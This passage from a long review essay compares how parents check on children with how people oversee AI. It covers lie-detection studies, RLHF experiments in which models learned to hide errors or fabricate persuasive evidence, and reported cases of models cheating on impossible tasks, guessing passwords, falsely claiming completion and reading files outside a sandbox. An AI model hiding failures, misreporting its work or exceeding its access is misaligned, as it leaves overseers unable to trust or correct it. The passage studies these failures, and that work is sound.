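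OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics were good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to develop tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

The testers had noticed something that no test measured, although they mostly described it as a change in tone rather than flattery. People were better at sensing that the model was wrong than at saying in advance what would make it wrong. But a vague doubt is easy to overrule when all the measurements are favorable, and only the reaction of millions of users settled the matter.

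### Can models work out what people meant?

One reply is that these mistakes matter less than they used to. The agents in Booth's game had only four numbers to go on, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and can often work out what an imperfect instruction means. If someone asks it to "delete the old photos" from a folder, it can infer that they probably want to keep their only wedding pictures.

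Ho and colleagues' results partly support this reply. People successfully taught the signal readers with the same feedback that misled the reward maximisers. A model that tries to work out what its user wants to achieve is much closer to the learner that people naturally expect. But how well the signal readers learned depended on their starting assumptions. One version assumed that the teacher valued particular tiles, not particular steps. It took longer to learn the task because it first had to discover that the path wasn't valuable in itself, and it recovered because the teacher kept correcting it.

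The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The simple fixes that Leike describes worked without anyone writing a perfect definition of loyalty. But models still sometimes do what a test rewards when it is fairly clear that nobody wants it. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks, although a sensible reading of the request was that it should report that the task couldn't be done. A more favourable reading of its record is also possible, because it tried to cheat in fewer than half of its attempts, and a system whose only goal was to pass would presumably have tried nearly every time.

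The password guessing in Anthropic's tests is a clearer failure. Few people who ask an assistant to do something on a website mean for it to break into an account when it hasn't been given the password. The models' training data surely covered enough computer security to make this clear, so a lack of understanding probably didn't cause the failure, which fits Soares's objection.

A model also can't infer what people intend if they haven't decided. Many of the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found concern questions that a company's staff may never have settled among themselves. If a model settles such a question sensibly, it has still made the decision for them, and they may not find out that a decision was needed.

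A model's ability to infer what people want isn't part of the procedure that trains it. Training on a test suite or a count of thumbs-up reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the developers intended it. If the scoring in a training task favours guessed passwords, training will make guessing more likely, even in a model that could explain exactly why its developers would object.

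## How well do parents check on their children?

Parents have advantages that should make them good supervisors and that few AI raters can match. They have known the child since birth, they care how the child turns out, and for years they are stronger and better informed than the child. But they often have to rely on the child's account of what happened. The people training Ho's virtual dogs misjudged how their rewards would work, but they could see every step the dog took.

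### Spotting a lie

To test whether parents can tell when their own child is lying, researchers need a child who has just lied and proof of the lie. Angela Evans and Kang Lee obtained both with an experiment described by the British Psychological Society. Children aged 8 to 16 took a ten-question quiz, with $10 for a perfect score. The answers were inside the test booklet, and the experimenter asked the children not to look at them. Two questions were impossible, such as who discovered Tunisia, so nobody could win honestly. Hidden cameras recorded who peeked while the experimenter was out of the room, and the experimenter then returned and asked the children whether they had looked. According to Hayward (2016), on the psychology news site PsyPost, 58 of the 108 children had peeked, and 49 of those denied it. The other 50 truthfully said they had not.

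Evans, Bender and Lee (2016), in *Can parents detect 8- to 16-year-olds' lies?*, showed videos of these denials to three groups of adults. Eighty parents watched their own child, while another 72 parents and 79 students without children watched other people's children. Jacobs reports in *Parents Can't Tell When Their Kids Are Lying* that each of those watching other people's children saw 23 true denials and 23 false ones. No group did reliably better than chance. Parents judging their own child were right 54% of the time, and the other two groups were right 51% of the time.

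Parents judging their own child, however, made a very different kind of mistake from the other two groups. They recognised 93% of true denials but only 8% of lies, according to Brock University's *Brock research shows parents struggle to detect their children’s lies*. They therefore believed liars almost as often as honest children. Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for this tendency to believe more than the evidence warrants. All three groups had it, but it was much stronger in parents watching their own child.

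The parents would also have scored 54% by believing every child, since the percentages imply that about 43 of the 80 children were telling the truth. The score therefore doesn't show any ability to tell when a child was lying. Of the 37 or so parents whose child was lying, about three noticed.

Average confidence in the three groups ranged from 70% to 76%. Adults who felt surer of a judgement were no more likely to be right, so nobody could have used confidence to pick out the judgements worth rechecking.

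This is partly unfair to parents, who saw a video of a denial and could not ask follow-up questions, such as how their son knew who discovered Tunisia. Some may have had doubts they didn't want to share with a researcher. Trust also works well when lies are rare, and it spares the child a lot of questioning, but parents who always believe their children aren't checking on them.

Adults in general do only slightly better. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by 1,858 children. On average, the adults were right 54.3% of the time, recognising 59.7% of true statements and 49.4% of lies. The later journal version gives 63.8% for true statements and 47.5% for lies, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*. Adults judging other adults score about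 the same, so a child's inexperience at lying doesn't seem to help the judge much.

Professionals such as police officers, social workers and teachers were right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for lay people. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.068, so differences in confidence accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in accuracy.

A majority vote among many adults would help them recognise true statements but not lies, because voting improves accuracy only when individuals are right more than half the time, and adults are not right that often about lies.

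Accuracy also varied widely around the average, from 32% to 68% in single experiments. Many of the interviews lasted only seconds and consisted of a few yes-or-no questions. A longer conversation might reveal more, although it also gives a skilled liar more information to use.

### Do children become harder to check as they grow?

Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2015) used longer accounts in *Adults' Detection of Deception in Children*. They interviewed 96 children aged 5 to 14 about an injury serious enough to send them to a hospital emergency room. Half described a real injury and half made one up. Parents coached half of each group for 10 to 20 minutes a day over the four days before the interview, with hints about what the interviewer would ask. Then 1,074 students each read one transcript and decided whether the child was telling the truth.

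Overall the students were right 50.5% of the time, but the results varied with age and coaching. The table gives the share of readers who believed each kind of account.

| Age | True, not coached | Invented, not coached | True, coached | Invented, coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 46% | 40% | 54% | 35% |
| 8–10 | 51% | 46% | 71% | 65% |
| 11–14 | 48% | 49% | 49% | 67% |

Readers caught 60% of the youngest children's uncoached lies and 65% of their coached ones, both better than chance. This was partly because readers tended to disbelieve the children, as they also rejected 54% of the true accounts from uncoached children of that age. When the children had been coached, however, readers believed true accounts much more often than invented ones. Perhaps five-year-olds start to contradict themselves when they have to remember the story, the parent's advice and the interviewer's question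 at once.

Coaching helped the older children deceive readers. Readers believed two-thirds of the coached, invented accounts from 11- to 14-year-olds but only half of the true ones, so they did worse than chance. They were also more confident when judging coached accounts than uncoached ones, although confidence was again unrelated to accuracy.

These percentages are less reliable than the total of 1,074 readers might suggest. Each cell of the table is based on eight children, so one or two gifted storytellers among them could shift a figure considerably. About eleven students read each transcript, but the statistical tests treated every reader as independent evidence.

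Gongola's figures also suggest that checking probably becomes less reliable as children mature, but the evidence is weak. Adults were right only about 60% of the time even with children aged 3 to 5, and that fell to 57% with those aged 6 to 9 and 52% with those aged 10 to 15. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and some individual studies found older children easier to judge.

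Older children may also tell fewer lies. *Truthful but Misleading*, a study of lying among Chinese children, cites earlier work with 108 children aged 8 to 16 in which those over 10 lied less often than the 8- to 10-year-olds. The older children were no better at hiding knowledge they should not have had. Weaker checking does little harm if a child's conduct improves faster than the checking declines. Optimists and pessimists disagree in large part about whether the same holds for AI systems.

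### What the child chooses to tell

Parents also keep track of where their children go, whom they see and what they do. Psychologists call this monitoring, and for years they thought it protected against delinquency. American television adverts recommended it too. In one, a parent says, "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!"

Researchers usually measured monitoring by how much parents knew about their children. In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) objected that this measure doesn't show how parents came to know it. They studied 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and measured separately what the children disclosed and what the parents did to find out, such as asking questions and setting rules. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. Children who disclosed more also broke fewer rules and had less contact with the police, and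 delinquency was more closely linked to disclosure than to any other source of parents' knowledge. Both results held for boys and girls, and in both the parents' and the children's answers.

Children who told their parents something had not necessarily volunteered it. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that only one item in Stattin and Kerr's measure of disclosure concerned the child's willingness to disclose. But later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines supported the main finding that parents knew what their adolescents revealed, and that parents who tried to monitor did not always learn anything. Adolescents are quite deliberate about what they reveal. Some tell part of the story, answer only if asked, avoid a subject, or lie. They disclose more when they think the matter is their parents' business or when they want help, and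 less when they want to escape control.

The link between disclosure and delinquency doesn't show that disclosure prevents delinquency, because a child who has been shoplifting has more to hide. In a Dutch study that followed children from 13 to 16, disclosure fell as delinquency rose, and parents relaxed their control at the same time. In *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006) say it is premature to conclude that parents can do nothing, since their behavior may influence how much their children tell them. Angry reactions to a confession don't seem to help. Active checking may also work for some families. Among young American adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised, mothers' questions were associated with a fall in delinquency.

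Evans similarly concludes from the peeking test that parents should build open communication early instead of trying to catch lies. Evans and Lee also found that simply asking children to promise to tell the truth was surprisingly effective, according to the British Psychological Society.

Developers who rely on a model's own account of its work are in a similar position to these parents. The account can be false. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that it had finished coding tasks that were impossible. Developers also risk repeating the angry parent's mistake. If a scoring rule takes away points whenever a model reports its own error, training will make those reports rarer, even if errors stay just as common.

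### What parents know about their children's use of AI

Several recent surveys compare what parents believe about their children's AI use with what the children report. For *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of the parents said their teenager did.

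The 13-point gap between parents' and teenagers' answers could come entirely from parents who were unsure. About three in ten parents said they weren't sure whether their teenager used chatbots, and 18% said their teenager did not, so the totals are compatible with every "yes" and "no" being correct. Some of those answers were surely wrong, but many parents knew that they didn't know. That puts them in a better position than the parents in the peeking test, because they could ask their teenager. However, about four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots.

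French parents underestimated AI use most among the youngest children. YouGov surveyed 970 children and 1,138 parents in June 2026 for Interface, a Berlin non-profit. The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) gives the results by age.

| Child's age | Children who said they used AI regularly | Parents who thought their child did |
|---|---|---|
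| 11–12 | 40% | 26% |
| 13–15 | 62% | 52% |
| 16–17 | 70% | 61% |

The gap narrowed with age, though it should have widened if children simply became harder to check as they grew. One possible reason is that parents of older teenagers assume everyone that age uses AI, which would make them right more often without knowing any more about their own child. Parents of younger children may also be relying on age limits. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

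Parents sometimes err on the side of suspicion. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) surveyed families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*. A fifth of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, but only 5% of teenagers said they did. For personal advice, the figures were 33% and 18%. Parents underestimated more ordinary uses, such as searching for information, which 39% of parents and 56% of teenagers mentioned. These parents were describing teenagers in general. A parent may well think that other people's children confide in chatbots but their own does not, much as parents in the peeking test trusted their own child most. Neither survey tested this.

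Some teenagers use chatbots in ways that would worry their parents. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and McClain and colleagues found that only 18% of parents would be comfortable with that. If teenagers tell a chatbot what they would once have told their parents, the parents lose their best source of information. There is no sign yet that this has happened on a large scale. *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 61% of 3,800 young Europeans surveyed found it easy to discuss personal matters with their parents, and 51% with a chatbot.

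All these comparisons treat the child's report as the truth, but children also have reasons to distort their answers. A 12-year-old may not admit to using something the rules forbid. Surveys therefore measure how often parents and children disagree, which is only a rough guide to how often parents are mistaken.

### Raising children without exact supervision

Parents miss most of their children's lies and learn about many of the others only because the children tell them. Yet most children grow up to share many of their parents' values and live peacefully with other people. This suggests that checking may not have to be reliable for the results to be good.

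The developmental psychologist Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that people have always faced an alignment problem, because every generation has to raise intelligent, independent beings who share its values. Gopnik thinks caregivers do this by passing on what earlier generations valued and discovered and by giving children a protected place to experiment, rather than by specifying what they want. People are often bad at recognising their own goals, and those goals conflict. Children then adapt the values they inherit to a world their parents did not grow up in. Gopnik believes the result has largely served the whole human community, "at least, so far".

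Gopnik suggests that developers could learn from how parents care for children. Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that developers should have an easier job than parents because they can inspect and alter a neural network directly. Both arguments depend on why child-rearing succeeds, and much of that success may be due to the child.

Children share their parents' biology. Gopnik notes that children and caregivers both have sophisticated abilities that help pass on values, including "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others think and want) and an intuitive grasp of teaching. A parent who praises a child badly can still pass on values, because the child tries to understand what the praise means. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, which may partly make up for not sharing human biology. But as Soares objects, a system can predict what people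 want without caring about it.

Children also grow slowly. A four-year-old who lies can do little damage, and adults have more than a decade to correct the child before the stakes become serious. By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only two months apart. Developers can run tens of thousands of tests in that time, whereas parents can't repeat a childhood, so AI systems may well be corrected more than children are. But a new ability may arrive before anyone has tested for the faults that come with it.

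Grandparents, teachers, siblings and friends help parents bring up a child, and they see different things. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall mention adolescents who confide in one parent but not the other, and older ones who tell their siblings as much as their mothers. One careless adult therefore rarely decides how a child turns out. But a fault that an AI developer misses is present in every copy of the model. Outside auditors provide some additional scrutiny, as when Anthropic's partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox.

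Most children have good reason to want to belong, and most do. They need friends, work and the goodwill of neighbours, and even as adults each is only one person among many. When an upbringing fails, courts and police limit the damage, so society doesn't have to rely on every parent succeeding. Today's AI systems also depend on people, for electricity and for permission to run, but nobody knows whether they have anything like a wish to belong. A system that could get what it needed without human help would lack one of the main reasons a badly raised adult has to behave well.

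Even if the comparison holds, a further problem is that Gopnik counts it as a success when children revise or reject their parents' values, because a changing world needs new ones. A developer who got the same result from an AI system would have produced an independent successor, which is close to what the pessimists fear. Gopnik accepts that truly autonomous systems would need help to form their own goals, but most developers are trying to build systems that remain under human direction.

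The success of child-rearing depends heavily on what children are like, so it is weak evidence that AI systems will turn out well under loose supervision. The findings about the adults apply better to AI, because they concern how people judge a statement when they have little other evidence, and the speaker need not be a child. A user who has grown fond of an assistant may well give it the benefit of the doubt, as parents do with their children. The exact error rates don't apply, because people who rate AI answers usually judge whether an answer is correct, not whether the speaker is sincere, and they can sometimes test the answer.

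Unlike the parents, the experimenters in the peeking test knew exactly who had lied, because they used hidden cameras and asked two questions that nobody could answer without cheating. Developers can do the same with an AI system, and far more often than a parent could, by recording its actions and setting it tasks that it can't complete honestly. Anthropic's staff caught the password guessing from such records.

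## Can people tell good AI answers from bad ones?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with an early form of RLHF. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in which the robot came closer to the goal.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp a ball but instead moved its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding it. On a flat screen, this looked much the same as a real grasp, and the person rating the clips rewarded it. The researchers addressed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

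The robots began by moving at random, and training strengthened whatever looked good to the raters in the clips, so the hand came to mislead them without anyone programming it to. The raters knew what a grasp was, but the video didn't show what they needed to recognise one. The white lines helped them see better without improving their judgement.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of mistake into a mathematical model. A rater sees a record of what an AI agent did, such as a video or a log file, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then scores the record by

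perceived reward = sum over possible events of (probability the rater gives them × their true reward)

Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it treats the reward they perceived as the true reward. With enough comparisons, it therefore selects whatever behaviour has the highest perceived reward.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. Installing CUDA earns another 10 points, and failing loses 5. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Because the user dislikes hidden failures, they lose 1 point more than open ones.

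Suppose the log includes the drivers but not CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will score the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so a hidden failure gets a higher score than a reported one, although it is worse. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the rewards are as follows.

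| | CUDA installs | CUDA fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown, true reward | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors shown, perceived reward | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true reward | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, perceived reward | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

RLHF will teach this agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. To prevent it here, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the penalty for hiding a failure were 5 points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 50%.

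Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure, stopping has a perceived reward of −4.4, while trying to install CUDA with the errors showing has a perceived reward of −2.5. RLHF will therefore teach the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show the rater that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that when perceived and true reward favour different behaviour, RLHF produces at least one of these two faults.

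They also tried telling the training algorithm what the rater could see and believed. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the better-informed version found it in three, one of them by luck. In the case shown in the table, the agent trained with the better-informed version still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings contain no information about which the user prefers. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to know exactly what each rater believes.

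The raters in these simulations were equations, so the results can't show how trusting real people are. A perfectly rational rater who knew how the agent usually behaved would get the average right even without seeing the errors. Experiments would have to test whether real raters come close to this.

### Readers and programmers as judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers trained language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training, using two tasks with known correct answers.

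The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. The model saw a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a difficult puzzle, and the solution counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average).

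For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept the 35 who did best in a trial round, dropping in particular those who simply agreed with the model. These raters could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

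The researchers used three training signals. For reading, one reward model was trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments like these, and a more general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Because raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This crude signal matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched each other.

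The table gives the results before and after RLHF.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly any more accurate, but raters approved more of their answers. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the reading run with the specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. In one of the reading runs, the raters ended up less accurate than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the raters in each run made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer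 on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

A developer who relies on ratings needs to know how many of the approved answers are wrong. In the run with the general reward model, about 52 of every 100 answers were right before RLHF and 48 were wrong. Raters approved 46.7% of the wrong answers, or 22.4. They made 40.8 mistakes in total, so they also rejected 18.4 right answers and approved the other 33.6. That makes 56 approved answers, of which 40% were wrong.

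The figures after RLHF follow from a small identity:

wrong answers approved = (all answers approved + raters' mistakes − right answers) / 2

For every 100 answers, approvals rose by 9.4, raters' mistakes rose by 7.4 and right answers fell by 1.8. Approvals of wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3, which is almost all of the increase in approvals. Raters now approved 65.4 answers, and 31.7 of those, or 48%, were wrong, up from 40%. About half of all the answers were wrong, so a rater's approval was now almost no evidence that an answer was right. The 40% and 48% are estimates, because Wen and colleagues measured how often raters approved wrong answers only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The rise of 9.3 doesn't depend on that measurement.

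The raters' comments help explain how the trained models persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented quotations supported them. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model quoted economic statistics that the researchers say it fabricated, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

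The programs changed in a similar way. Raters usually began by looking for familiar errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

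As a control, the researchers instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. So the increase in persuasive mistakes came mainly from the flawed training signals rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Rushed raters and missing stories

One objection is that the raters had only three minutes with 3,700 words, which most adults need about 15 minutes to read. Earlier readers had little trouble with the same passages when they could take their time, which is how the researchers got an answer key. The experiment measures how well people judge when they can't read everything they are supposed to check. This is still common. Visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena may spend only a minute on a comparison, and few developers could pay raters to spend an hour on each answer.

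This explanation fits the programmers less well. They could run the code and used about nine of their ten minutes, yet their false positive rate reached 48%. More time would probably have helped them too, but only if they had used it to write harder tests than the two or three simple ones they normally wrote.

A more damaging objection concerns how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the code from the experiment, which they had planned to build on. They noticed that the trained reading model chose the same letter for nearly every answer, and that even before RLHF it chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

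This seemed to happen because the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and in 86–88% of cases it classified the shortened one as lacking enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward models, which were not given the story at all, had no way to identify it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

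They then repeated the run that used the general reward model, with a newer language model that could take in the whole story. They also gave the story to the reward model and let the language model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

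The original paper's first author replied that the reward model was deliberately not given the whole story, because human judges in earlier work hadn't been able to read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortened text. Their argument seems stronger, because the paper presents its setup as ordinary RLHF, and a developer who found that a model didn't have the material it was answering questions about would fix that first.

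The human raters had the full story on their screens and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The failed replication did not include human raters, so it doesn't undermine this finding, but it does make it doubtful that normal training would produce arguments so persuasive and so often wrong. Chandna and colleagues also had enough computing power to test only one of the three training signals. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. Two easy tests are a poor reward, but similarly faulty tests do occur in real training, and here the training signal missed the same errors as the people judging the result.

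The replication gives the optimists some support. It suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, a correct answer earns approval more easily than a convincing wrong one. It also suggests that when a task is too hard for the model, or the reward model lacks the information to check the answer, training mostly rewards answers for looking right. Lang and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about raters who can't see what an agent did.

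The models in the original experiment are also old and small, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers each. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but raters might find the remaining ones harder to spot. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some later evidence that the pattern extends beyond one experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. The study did not measure how many false answers people accepted, so it supports the direction of the original result but not its size. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in commercial products, and GPT-4o's flattering update shows how serious the problem can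 become before a developer reacts.

### What sways raters

A rater who can't check whether an answer is correct may judge it by how it sounds. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research on what raters reward without meaning to. Raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and they prefer answers that agree with the user. Reward models trained on human judgements also favour longer answers. Raters can usually see these qualities at a glance, but checking whether an answer is true may take an hour.

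Length is the clearest example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people tended to choose the longer of two answers across several collections of human ratings. Some of the apparent improvement in models trained on human preferences disappears when researchers control for length. But a longer answer may be better because it covers more of the question. Two methods for removing the effect of length from reward models made the models worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled their mistakes on questions where people had chosen the longer answer. Developers who correct for length may therefore remove part of what people wanted.

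The evidence that raters reward agreement has weakened as researchers have looked more closely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that pressure towards agreement exists in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and the instructions to raters.

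People may even be less susceptible to flattery, jargon and vagueness than the AI models used to judge answers in their place. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared ordinary answers with versions altered to be longer, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, which means they had no overall preference for it. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Reward models also scored jargon and vagueness much more favorably than people did. This is a problem for the proposal to replace human raters with AI judges, which don't tire but may favor flattery more than people do.

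Who does the rating may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that someone might reward a reply that endorses a mistake because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake. They conjecture that, if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. This would help explain how users could reward flattery with a thumbs-up while paid raters, who have no stake in someone else's business plan, show little preference for it.

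On questions of value, some ratings may not express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. In two collections of ratings used for RLHF, they found that inconsistent raters pushed the results in a particular direction as well as adding noise. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

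These figures show that the verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts depended on whose answers the developer chose to count. Nobody could tell from a reward model trained on either set of answers that this choice had mattered. The consistent raters may still have been wrong, since people can make the same mistake repeatedly.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All measurements of human error assume that somebody knows the right answer. As models improve, this assumption is getting harder to defend.

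*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems that experts in theoretical physics supplied along with solutions. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several of them wrong. The researchers looked more closely, consulted the experts, and found that most of these apparent mistakes came from subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, every disputed answer turned out to be right, and Astra had failed on only one problem.

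This was a careful project whose experts were working on problems of their own. Other answer keys have had much less attention. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, compared the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading. The exam's reviewers were experts, but like the readers with three minutes for a long story, they had little time. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a model that answered every biology and chemistry question correctly would score only about 71% on them.

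A test can mark answers incorrectly even when its answer key is correct. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes wrong keys from two other problems. A question may be ambiguous, with a key that accepts only one of several reasonable readings, or the automatic grading may be faulty. For example, a grading program that expects "4" may reject "$4.00".

Errors in the answer key matter more as the model gets better. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, but the key marks 5 of those 50 as wrong. The key then marks 55 answers as wrong in total. A rater who judges every answer perfectly will approve 5 of those 55, and so will appear to have a false positive rate of 9%. If a better model answers 95 correctly and the key again marks 5 of the correct answers as wrong, it marks only 10 as wrong in total, and the same rater will appear to have a false positive rate of 50%.

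Mislabeled answers probably make little difference to the experiment with readers and programmers. Several people without time limits had agreed on the reading answers, the programs faced dozens of tests, and the models got many questions wrong. Mislabeling would matter much more in a study of how well people judge a model like Astra, because some of the raters' supposed errors would be cases where they and the model were right and the label was wrong.

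Rechecking the answer key whenever a strong model disagrees with it is sensible but finds only some of the errors. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, the model's answer matches the key and nobody has a reason to look again. Researchers who want an unbiased estimate of errors in the key also need to recheck a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree.

### Judgements that people make well

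The physicists had overlooked errors in their own calculations, but they also showed skill by recognising those errors once a different answer gave them a reason to look. As Leike's principle predicts, they could judge a correct solution that they had failed to produce. Weaker models in the same study made some mistakes that Chandra and colleagues think would have been obvious to an expert. Errors by Anthropic's Opus were subtler, so experts will probably catch fewer of the mistakes that remain as models improve.

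The 2017 project that produced the deceptive robot hand also produced one of the best examples of good human judgement. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip over about 70 hours of simulated practice, guided by about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. Almost anyone can see which of two robots is closer to doing a backflip, even though few people could describe a good one in terms of angles and speeds.

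In some of the video games tested, human feedback worked better than the game's score for training AI. It could also teach goals that the score did not reward. In one racing game, for example, people trained a car to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

A backflip is easy to judge because it happens entirely on camera, lasts a few seconds and takes no specialist knowledge to assess. The same kind of judge got the grasping task wrong, though it looked just as simple, because they couldn't see depth. With the white lines in place, people could tell a real grasp from a false one. Being able to run the code gave the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment similar help. Before the model was trained with RLHF, they judged 69% of its programs correctly, with ten minutes for each and no help from AI. But running a program reveals only the faults that the chosen tests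 trigger, and the trained model's programs failed mostly on tests that the raters hadn't thought to write.

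## Do people know how well they are judging?

The programmers who approved nearly half of the wrong programs would have done less harm if they had known which of their verdicts were doubtful, because someone else could have rechecked those. People can tell which of their verdicts are doubtful if they are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Overconfidence and poor discrimination

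Suppose Maria and Tom each check 100 AI answers and say how sure they are of each verdict. Both get 80 verdicts right.

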